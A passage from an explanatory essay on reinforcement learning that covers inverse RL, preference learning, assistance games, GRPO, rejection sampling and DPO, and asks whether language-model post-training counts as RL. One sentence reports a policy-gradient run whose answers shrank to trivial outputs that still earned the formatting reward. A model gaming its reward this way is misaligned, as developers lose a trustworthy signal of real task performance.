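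The difficulty remains even with perfect labels. Levine and colleagues consider a learner that is given the best action for every recorded state and copies it with an error rate of ε. Over H steps, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake leads to others, as with the imitating driver who left the road. If someone can label the states the learner itself reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For 50 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is 2.5 mistakes and Hε is 0.05.

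Checking an offline policy before using it is also hard. A developer can weight each recorded course by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the old one, but this requires multiplying the ratios for all the actions in the course. If the new policy makes each of 50 actions 1.2 times as likely, that course gets a weight of about 9,100 and dominates the estimate.

### Where the objective comes from

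In all the settings so far, the reward is given. In inverse RL, the learner has to infer it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The tutoring program would watch an expert tutor and look for a reward function that makes the expert's choices optimal.

The main difficulty is that many rewards fit the expert's behavior. A reward of zero for everything fits any expert, because it makes every action optimal. More realistic rewards can fit the same behavior too. Suppose the expert lets the stuck student struggle. This fits the rewards from the example above, where struggling gives a reward of 0 now and leads to a state worth 3. But the expert might instead value struggle for its own sake, so that it gives a reward of 2.7 at once and nothing later. In both cases, struggling has a return of 2.7 and showing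 the answer has a return of 1. Even an expert who sometimes errs, and errs less often when the difference in return is large, would behave the same under both.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, calculates the size of this ambiguity for an expert who chooses every action with some probability and favors better ones. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers, but the expert's policy supplies only 300 independent ones, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state. The paper shows that these correspond exactly to the values of the states, which could be anything.

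They also show that the observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if the same reward drives behavior under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. In the tutoring example, the observer could watch the last lesson before the student leaves the course, when there are no later states to improve. An expert who cares about later learning would now show the answer, for a reward of 1 rather than 0, while an expert who values struggle for its own sake would still let the student struggle.

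The ambiguity matters less when the goal is only to perform as well as the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, though it may never recover the expert's reward. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a tutor might be exercises solved, minutes spent and times the student gave up. A program that matches the expert's expected total for each feature gets the same expected reward as the expert whatever the weights are, so the algorithm doesn't have to find the expert's weights.

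But that reassurance applies to the environment where the expert worked. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that it can fail in another environment if the reward may depend on which state an action leads to. A learned reward can then fit the original environment perfectly and still give arbitrary expected rewards to every action whose outcome probabilities differ in the new one.

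Demonstrations have other limits. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that inverse RL needs good demonstrations, struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and assumes that people demonstrate what they would want from a machine, which they often don't. For example, a human tutor might set short exercises because marking is tiring, but not want a program to do the same.

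Preference-based RL uses comparisons rather than demonstrations. The setting is an MDP in which the learner doesn't see the reward. A judge compares two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and picks the better one. Skalse and colleagues model these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula used for InstructGPT's reward model, but replace the difference between two scores with β(G₁ − G₂), where G is a trajectory's return and β measures the judge's reliability.

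Comparisons can settle questions that demonstrations leave open, depending on what the teacher compares. If the teacher compares only complete courses from the same starting point, the comparisons can't distinguish the two explanations of the expert's behavior, because each course has the same total reward under both. Comparisons of single steps can distinguish them, because the first explanation predicts that showing the answer will rank above struggling, and the second predicts the reverse. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this model and with unlimited data, comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward for every possible transition. The model assumes, though, that a teacher who sees a single step scores only that step, whereas a real teacher would probably also consider where it leads.

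A teacher who never makes mistakes when comparing outcomes reveals less than one who does. Suppose a perfectly consistent teacher ranks mastery above a pass and a pass above a failure. The program must choose between a safe course that always ends in a pass and a risky one that is equally likely to end in mastery or failure. If mastery, a pass and failure are worth 10, 9 and 0, the safe course is better, with an average value of 9 against 5. If they are worth 10, 1 and 0, the risky course is better, with an average of 5 against 1. The teacher's ranking is the same in both cases, so no number of comparisons between outcomes will show which course is better.

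When a teacher's choices are inconsistent, how often they prefer one outcome to another shows how far apart they value the two. With β = 1, if a teacher prefers a pass to a failure 73% of the time and mastery to a pass 88% of the time, the gaps are 1 and 2. Setting failure at 0 makes a pass worth 1 and mastery worth 3, so the risky course has the higher average value, 1.5 compared with 1. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the teacher's mistakes come from tiredness instead of from close calls, the program will infer the wrong gaps.

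Assistance games make the person a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching what the human does. Its objective from the start is to maximize the human's reward, whereas a robot that copied the goals of someone making coffee would try to get coffee for itself.

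Because both players gain when the robot understands θ, the human has a reason to teach, and good teaching can differ from expert behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about making paperclips and staples, and the same numbers work for tutoring. A teacher gives algebra practice a weight of 0.48 and geometry practice 0.52. The teacher writes two exercises, then the program writes either 90 on one topic or 50 on each.

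| Teacher writes | Teacher's part | Program writes | Program's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 geometry | 1.04 | 90 geometry | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

A teacher working alone would write two geometry exercises. From these, the program would infer a preference for geometry and write far too many geometry exercises. Writing one exercise of each kind is slightly worse in itself, but it lets the program infer that the topics matter about equally. Inverse RL can't account for this kind of teaching because it assumes that the observed person acts as if nobody were learning from them.

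Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state. There is always a best pair that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the human's best strategy therefore generally depends on what the robot currently believes, just as a good teacher's explanation depends on what the student already understands.

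In practice, the robot also needs a model of how people behave, which it wouldn't need if it were given the reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the builder had in mind. PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, easily learned to build a house when it was given the goal. Without the goal, a basic version contributed nothing to the house, and the best of several improved versions contributed 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues think the assistant learned to do very little because the clearest signal early in training was that placing or breaking a block is usually a mistake.

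Their own method trains a network to predict the builder's actions and the rewards, and plans with those predictions. It contributed 27% of the house. A simulated builder completed 71% of the structure with about 200 block actions when working alone, and 80% with 158 when working with this assistant. Real people also needed fewer actions with the assistant. These results show that assistance games can work well beyond toy problems, though a Minecraft house is a much more definite goal than most of what people want from a tutor.

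### Continual and multi-agent settings

These definitions mostly describe the learner's environment and feedback. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* objects to this emphasis because researchers have standard mathematical models of an environment, such as bandits, MDPs and POMDPs, but no agreed model of an agent. An algorithm such as Q-learning is only one example of what could be inside an agent. The paper recommends developing a standard model. The lack of one matters when drawing conclusions about a trained system from its problem setting, because two programs that earn the same return in the same MDP may work quite differently inside.

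The paper also challenges a second assumption, that learning ends when the learner finds a solution. Its third "dogma" is the reward hypothesis. In continual RL, the learner has to keep adapting, and methods designed to settle on an answer can do badly. Suppose a lesson has averaged 0.8 over 1,000 students when a curriculum change cuts its true average to 0.2. After 100 more students, the plain average is still 0.75, while an estimate that moves a tenth of the way towards each new score is about 0.20. Sutton and Barto note that such an estimate never fully converges, which is a drawback in a fixed problem but an advantage in a changing one.

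In multi-agent RL, several learners act in the same environment. If two programs tutor the same student, the effect of one program's hints depends on what the other does. As each program learns, the results of the other's actions change, even in the same state, so an MDP with fixed transition probabilities no longer describes what either program faces.

The learners may also have different goals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to a robot that serves several people with different rewards. Honest teaching is in everyone's interest when the robot serves one person, but when it serves several, a person may gain by exaggerating their preferences. For example, a parent who mildly prefers algebra might demonstrate only algebra, to outweigh a teacher who wants a balance. Fickinger and colleagues study a version in which people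 demonstrate their preferences by choosing among bandit arms and receive the rewards of the arms they choose. To mislead the robot, a person must then choose a worse arm, and they examine how far this discourages people from doing so.

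## Which of these settings language-model training belongs to

Language-model training fits more than one of these settings. When a model writes one answer to one prompt, developers can treat the task as an MDP with one action per token, or as a contextual bandit with one action per answer. A long task in which the model uses tools is usually a partially observed MDP. Some researchers argue that training on single answers is so simple that it is RL only in name.

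### One action per token or one per answer

*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines both a token-level and a response-level version. In the token-level MDP, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. In the response-level version, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends after one step. This version is a contextual bandit because the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote.

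The two versions differ enormously in the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model has 50,000 actions at each step of the token-level MDP. In the bandit, it has about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens each. But the simplest policy-gradient method makes the same update in both, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) = r(x, y) · Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

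The left side treats the answer as one action, and the right side treats each token as an action that earns the final reward. This choice starts to matter when training uses something about the intermediate states, such as a value estimate, a per-step reward or a discount factor.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that developers commonly set the discount factor to 1 and give a reward only at the end. A lower discount factor would make a correct answer worth less the longer it was. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would shrink to about 0.37 if the answer took 100 tokens and 0.007 if it took 500.

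They also point out that the transitions are deterministic, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. It is unusual for the transition rule to be trivial and known in advance, although deterministic transitions are not unusual in themselves, since the moves of a Rubik's cube are deterministic too. A robot has to discover what its actions do, whereas a model that writes "42" always gets the existing text with "42" added at the end, so only the reward is unknown.

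Lambert compares standard RL with RLHF for language models as follows:

| | Standard RL | RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Learned from scratch | A pretrained language model |
| Source of reward | The environment | A learned model of preferences |
| Effect on the next situation | Actions change it | Usually none |
| Action | One move | A whole answer |
| Timing of reward | Often at each step | Usually once per answer, undiscounted |
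| Length of episode | Many steps | Often one step |

Lambert concludes that the implementation is "very distinct from traditional RL", but the differences listed in the rows are not all of the same kind. Whether the problem is a bandit depends on how an action affects the next situation and how long the episode lasts. A pretrained starting policy makes exploration easier without changing the type of problem, and a robot could start with one too. A learned reward model gives developers more control over what training favors, but the learner still receives a score for something it tried.

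### How GRPO works

The dispute is mainly about Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became well known when the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. GRPO resembles PPO but saves computation by not using a value network. It estimates whether an answer is better than expected by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt.

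For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and each receives a reward. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and a program gives 1 to the one correct answer and 0 to the others. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The objective for the prompt is

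J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ)Aᵢ) − β · KLᵢₜ ]

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer, and ρᵢₜ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its original probability, which PPO also clips. The last term is the KL penalty.

If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This can become common. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems of mixed difficulty, in groups of eight answers per problem. The share of groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end.

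### The argument that it is RL in name only

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue from two assumptions that researchers commonly make when they model this training as an MDP:

- **States:** A state is only the prompt followed by the model's own past actions.
- **Credit:** The model gets one reward at the end, and training spreads it evenly over the tokens.

They conclude that the MDP is "degenerate" and amounts to a contextual bandit, and that GRPO reduces to what they call filtered iterative SFT. In this method, a model repeatedly writes answers, a checker marks them, and fine-tuning makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In one abstract they wrote that the problem "doesn't quite need the RL/GRPO apparatus".

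The reduction starts from the GRPO objective above and goes through these steps:

1. Set β to 0, which drops the KL penalty.
2. Drop the clipping, so that each token contributes ρᵢₜAᵢ.
3. Take the gradient. Just after the model has written its answers, every ratio is 1, so each token contributes (Aᵢ/|yᵢ|) · ∇log π(token). This is the SFT gradient for that token, multiplied by a weight.
4. Separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. If p is the fraction correct, every correct answer has advantage √((1−p)/p) and every wrong one has −√(p/(1−p)).
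5. Replace these two weights with constants of equal size.

After step 4, the update for the group of four adds 1.73 times the SFT gradient for the correct answer and subtracts 0.58 times the SFT gradient for each wrong one. (It also averages over the group and over the tokens of each answer.)

Dropping the KL penalty often does not weaken the argument, because many developers leave it out, as Chaudhry did. Clipping has no effect if the developer makes only one update per batch of answers, because the ratios are still 1. With several updates per batch, the KL penalty and clipping can matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues used GRPO without the KL penalty to train a model that reads text and images, training collapsed partway through. Only about 1% of ratios were clipped in their tests, yet results with and without clipping differed greatly. A basic policy-gradient method without clipping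 remained stable, but its answers shrank to trivial outputs that earned the reward for correct formatting. Samineni and colleagues omit clipping from the algebra but include it in the fine-tuning method they test.

Step 5 changes the algorithm itself. In GRPO, the correct answers and the wrong answers in a group always have equal total weight, which is 1.73 each in the example. With constants of 0.5, the one correct answer has a weight of 0.5 and the three wrong answers have a total of 1.5, so training mostly makes the wrong answers less likely. The constants give equal totals only when half the answers are correct.

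None of these steps uses the assumption about states, which is needed for the separate conclusion that the problem is a bandit. The reduction needs only a final reward with two possible values and equal credit for every action. It would therefore also work for a policy-gradient chess player that learned only from wins and losses, whose training could be redescribed as imitating its wins and avoiding its losses. MENACE, the matchbox tic-tac-toe player, also adjusted every box used in a game according to the result. If the reduction showed that GRPO isn't RL, it would be a reason to say these systems aren't RL either.

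### How similar the results are

Samineni and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Countdown, where the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model wrote five answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model | Test | Before | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct and wrong answers | Fine-tuning on correct answers only |
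|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 0.1 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Countdown | 0.1 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 22.7 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 0.1 | 71.4 | 65.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 75.1 | 84.6 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Countdown | 0.0 | 56.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 |

With Qwen3-8B, a larger model, GRPO reached 92.1% on GSM8K and fine-tuning on both kinds of answers reached 91.5%. With Deepseek-math-7B-Instruct, also larger, GRPO reached 82.4% and fine-tuning reached 83.7%.

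GSM8K is a weak test of the difference, because almost any method did well on it. Even fine-tuning the two small Qwen models only to make wrong answers less likely brought them to 55.3% and 76.0%. Deepseek-math-7B-Instruct had already been trained on mathematics but scored only 0.07% at the start, so much of its gain probably came from learning to give answers in the form the checker required.

The methods differ more clearly on Countdown. Fine-tuning only on wrong answers scored zero with both small Qwen models. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO scored 5.5 points higher than fine-tuning that used both right and wrong answers. The test had about 1,000 problems, so the choice of problems alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but variation between training runs might. The results support the claim that the simpler method performs similarly on these tasks, but they don't show that the algorithms are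 equivalent.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives another reason not to generalize from GSM8K. It finds that several shortcuts, including training with noisy rewards or only on wrong answers, work mainly on tasks the base model already does well. They fail on unfamiliar tasks, even where standard RL can succeed.

### Why answers get longer

Models often write longer answers as GRPO training continues. Samineni and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's formula, while some other researchers take it as a sign that the models are learning to reason. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Long wrong answers therefore lose less probability per token than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favors shorter ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like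 Training* (2025) had already described this bias and reported it in open-source PPO implementations too.

In the Countdown experiment with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the added length came mainly from wrong answers. Correct answers grew only slightly, while wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer. Selection could explain some of this, because a model that has learned to solve the easy problems gets only the harder ones wrong. But when Samineni and colleagues trained the model only on correct answers, it also improved, and its wrong answers stayed about as long as its correct ones. This suggests training on wrong answers contributes to the growth.

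Dividing by length can't be the whole explanation, though. Chaudhry removed this division by using a version of GRPO that gives every token in a batch the same weight, and the answers still became longer. After training on problems of mixed difficulty, the share of answers that reached the length limit on a harder set of problems rose from 13% to 48%, even though any answer that reached the limit scored zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and a larger effect in GSPO, a related method that computes probability ratios for whole answers. In GSPO, the bias tends to make answers shorter.

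Longer answers may also help. Most of the improvement in Chaudhry's experiment came on the hardest third of the test problems, where the GRPO-trained model's answers reached the length limit most often. This is consistent with harder problems needing more working, but it doesn't show that the extra tokens caused the improvement. Length alone is poor evidence of better reasoning, since a flawed formula and a useful habit can both increase it.

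### What ordinary fine-tuning lacks

The method that Samineni and colleagues call fine-tuning differs from ordinary SFT in where the answers come from. Ordinary SFT uses answers collected in advance, which *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes as off-policy learning in the most direct sense. GRPO and filtered iterative SFT keep collecting new answers from the current model. The difference matters for the same reason as in the driving example, where recordings of a good driver never showed how to recover from a mistake. When a model writes its own training answers, they include its own mistakes, and the scores apply to the situations those mistakes lead to.

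Chaudhry tested how much it matters that a model learns from newly collected answers. One version of a model was fine-tuned on correct answers that the base model had written before training began, and another learned with GRPO on the same problems. The GRPO version scored 8 to 11 points higher, even though Chaudhry had tried nine configurations of fine-tuning on each set of problems and only one of GRPO. In one comparison, collecting new answers for fine-tuning over three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. Possible causes of the remaining gap include GRPO's use of wrong answers as well as correct ones, and its collection of new answers at each of 300 steps. The result comes from one synthetic task and doesn't contradict Samineni and colleagues, whose fine-tuning method collects new answers throughout training.

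Ordinary SFT also cannot use wrong answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using only the correct answers in some runs and only the wrong ones in others. Qwen3-4B scored 94.0% on the test after training only on wrong answers, compared with 93.9% after GRPO. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on correct answers improved its first attempts, but it solved fewer problems than before training when allowed more than eight attempts at each.

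Their explanation is that making one correct answer more likely takes probability away from every alternative, including other correct answers. Making a wrong token less likely shifts its probability to the alternatives, mostly to those that were already likely. This only helps if some good alternatives are already likely, which fits the failure of the same approach on Countdown.

A method in which the model samples its own answers and learns from both good and bad scores meets the earlier test that behavior changes because of scores for things the learner itself tried. Calling it SFT accurately describes the form of the gradient but leaves out where the data and the weights come from.

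Classifying this training as a bandit problem doesn't exclude it from RL, since bandits are a simple kind of RL problem. But actions in a bandit problem don't affect the next situation, so knowing that developers trained a model with GRPO isn't enough to infer that they trained it to plan over many interactions.

### Credit for individual steps

Spreading the reward evenly across steps is a choice of method. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and one attempt goes wrong at the second of four steps. A developer with good estimates of the chance of success could instead credit each step with the change it made to that chance.

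| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | Credit for the step | GRPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Useful start | 50% | 60% | +0.1 | −1 |
| 2. Error | 60% | 10% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3. Calculation | 10% | 10% | 0 | −1 |
| 4. Wrong answer | 10% | 0% | −0.1 | −1 |

GRPO makes the useful first step less likely after this attempt. Equal credit is noisy, but the error tends to cancel out over many attempts because a useful step appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

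Such step-by-step estimates can come from PPO's value network or from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe a dataset in which people labelled individual steps, as well as methods that estimate the labels automatically. For example, a developer can have the model continue ten times from the end of step 2 and count how often it succeeds. The developer can easily restart from any point in a single answer because the text up to that point is the whole state. All these methods use the token-level structure that the response-level version leaves out.

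They don't always improve results. In Samineni and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, PPO scored slightly below GRPO with both Deepseek-math-7B-Instruct (81.9%) and Qwen3-8B (91.8%). Answers in those experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, and step-by-step credit should matter more when many steps separate a mistake from the reward. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods still assign credit from the complete final result.

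### Agents with tools

In agent training, the model takes actions outside its own text, and the environment responds. A coding agent, for example, opens a file, reads an error message, changes a line and runs the tests. The model doesn't control the contents of the error message. If the model deletes a file, the file is still missing ten turns later, even if nothing in the text mentions the deletion.

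*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on single answers as a degenerate MDP with one step, much as Samineni and colleagues do, but still calls it RL. It describes agent training as a partially observed MDP with many steps, where actions include both text and tool calls and the reward may arrive at the end or along the way.

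*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a text adventure game. The agent writes "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, which only partly describes the game's state. The guide assumes that transitions are deterministic, as they are when appending tokens, but here the game determines the result and the agent has to discover it. *AgentRL* (2025) makes this difference explicit by defining the state as the environment's state paired with the text available to the model. In both papers, the state includes more than past actions.

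Actions that only gather information also become useful. A coding agent can run a test to find out which function is broken, and a tutor can ask a diagnostic question. A model that answers a single prompt without tools can generate more reasoning before it answers, but it can't gather new information.

The training algorithm changes much less than the problem does. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the model's actions and the environment's responses. Only the action probabilities depend on the model's parameters, so the environment's part drops out of the policy gradient, and developers can use GRPO without knowing how the environment works. According to *Self-Credit* (2026), standard multi-turn GRPO still applies one advantage to every token in a run. So with a reward for success or failure, the algebra that turns GRPO into weighted fine-tuning on the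 model's own output still works, even though the problem is now clearly sequential.

Equal credit is a bigger weakness in long runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that single answers range from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, while agents often take 10 to more than 100 turns and use 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, every sensible action afterwards receives the same penalty as the mistake.

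Researchers are therefore working on credit for individual turns. Of the 56 credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey, 31 are for agents or for both agents and reasoning, and 4 are for systems with several agents. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit at the boundaries between tool calls, since each call changes the information available to the agent. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates how much credit an action deserves from how to divide it among the action's tokens. If training averages over all tokens, an action written in 200 tokens can have ten times the influence of an equally good action written in 20.

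It is also harder to measure which of an agent's actions helped. When a model gives a single answer, a developer can restart from the same text and try something else, but an agent may encounter the same text with different files, web pages or server settings. Zhang proves that records of text, actions and rewards can be compatible both with an action having raised the chance of success and with it having lowered that chance. A developer can avoid this problem by restoring the environment to the same state and trying both actions, but this isn't always possible on a live website.

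*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports how RL changed one tool-using agent. On 100 tasks, the agent solved 18 that it had failed before RL and failed one that it had solved. It explored more and made more tool calls, and the average number of tool errors per run rose from 5.9 to 8.8. The error rate per call rose by only 4.1 percentage points, so most of the extra errors came from making more calls. More exploration can give an agent information it needs, but as training continued, this agent's conversations kept getting longer after the reward had stopped rising.

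## The line between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Three common methods fall between ordinary SFT, which uses answers that someone else wrote, and policy-gradient RL, which uses scored answers from the model itself. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune a model on its own best answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train it on pairs of better and worse answers, which they usually collect in advance. In on-policy distillation, the model writes an answer and a stronger model grades each token. Whether these methods count as RL depends on whether RL is defined by its objective, the source of its data or the kind of feedback it uses.

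### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker or reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the answers that pass. Each answer contributes

Δθ ∝ k(x, y) · ∇θ log π(y | x)

where k is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. For the answers that pass, this is the ordinary SFT update. But if the current model wrote the answers, it is also the simplest policy-gradient update, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, include this procedure among their RL algorithms and point out that it is equivalent to SFT on the model's own correct answers.

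The method has many versions, several of which *RL in Name Only?* describes:

| Method | What the model writes | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) | One solution per problem, always taking the likeliest next token | Keeps solutions with a correct final answer, and repeats |
| RFT (rejection sampling fine-tuning) | Several random solutions per problem | Keeps the correct ones and trains once |
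| RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) | A batch of answers | Keeps the highest-scoring ones, and repeats |
| ReST (reinforced self-training) | Several answers per prompt | Weights each answer by its reward instead of filtering |
| ReST-EM | Several answers per prompt | Restarts from the original model in every round |

Random sampling helps with hard problems. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, sixteen random attempts include at least one correct solution 81% of the time. Always taking the most likely token gives the same solution every time, so if that solution is wrong, the problem adds nothing to training.

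Filtering out wrong answers preserves the relative frequencies of the correct ones. Suppose a model gives one correct answer to a question 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 20%. The two correct answers make up 75% and 25% of the filtered data, so a model that fits the data perfectly is always right and still gives the first answer three times as often as the second. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, of all models that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

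The update also depends on how many correct answers the developer keeps. Let p be the probability that the model solves a problem. On average, keeping every correct answer gives the basic policy-gradient update, ∇p, while keeping one correct answer per problem gives the supervised update, ∇p divided by p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives ∇p divided by √(p(1−p)) if we ignore its length adjustment and assume large groups.

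| Chance of solving the problem | Weight on ∇p if every correct answer is kept | Weight if one is kept per problem | Weight in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.01 | 10 |

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) cites a general result that, with right-or-wrong rewards, several popular RL-style algorithms each maximize some increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer. On a single problem, they all aim to raise p. They differ in how much weight they give to easy and hard problems, and the label "SFT" or "RL" isn't enough to determine that weighting.

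Rejection sampling lowers the probability of wrong answers only indirectly, by raising the probability of correct ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why a developer might want this. The logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so an objective that rewards making old wrong answers less likely may have no maximum, and the model can break down. Leaving out wrong answers removes this danger, but it also keeps the model closer to whatever produced the data, which limits how far it can improve before it has to generate new answers. *Agent Q* (2024) found that filtered fine-tuning tended to do worse than standard RL, particularly on reasoning, whereas *RL in Name Only?* found small differences on most of its tests.

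### Is fine-tuning on curated data RL?

Answers kept for training become stale as training changes the model that wrote them. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) addresses this case. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), that paper treats SFT as maximizing a loose lower bound on the RL objective.

The bound follows from a simple inequality. Let u be the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote the data, π₀. The current model's expected reward is the average of u · r over the old data. Because u is always at least 1 + log u, and assuming rewards are never negative,

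E[r] under π ≥ average over the old data of r · (1 + log u)

Training can change only one part of the right side, the average of r · log π(y | x). If correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect answers get 0, maximizing that average is SFT on the correct answers.

When u is 1, the two sides are equal. When an answer has become five times as likely, it contributes 5 to the left side but 2.6 to the right, so the bound gets looser as the model changes. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by multiplying each answer's update by u, within limits. This doesn't always help. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that the reweighted version did worse than plain SFT on one mathematics benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and on another benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

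The bound gives good reason to expect SFT on selected answers to raise expected reward, but it doesn't justify calling that training RL. The bound also holds when people wrote every answer and every answer has a reward of 1, which is ordinary SFT. If RL included every method that raises a lower bound on expected reward, imitation would be a form of RL.

Recent papers often classify methods by the form of the update instead. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, lists repeated fine-tuning on a model's own output as a kind of SFT. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, uses "SFT" for repeated rounds of fine-tuning on verified runs and "RL" for a later stage in which the agent acts in live environments and programs check the results. If the test is whether behavior changes because of scores for things the learner tried itself, repeatedly fine-tuning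 a model on its own filtered answers already counts as RL. The case is weaker for a single round, because the model never tries again after the update.

### Direct preference optimization

The RL stage of standard RLHF trains a policy π to maximize E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the starting model, also called the reference model. DPO skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on preference comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, describes it as training "without reinforcement learning", but its loss is derived from the same RL objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation.

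The first step is to find the best policy for a given reward. For a prompt x, it is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, rewrite the objective in terms of π*:

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest there.

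The second step solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula for preferences uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answers have the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels.

The last step replaces π* with the model in training and chooses its parameters to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. If w is the answer the judge preferred and l is the one the judge rejected, the loss is

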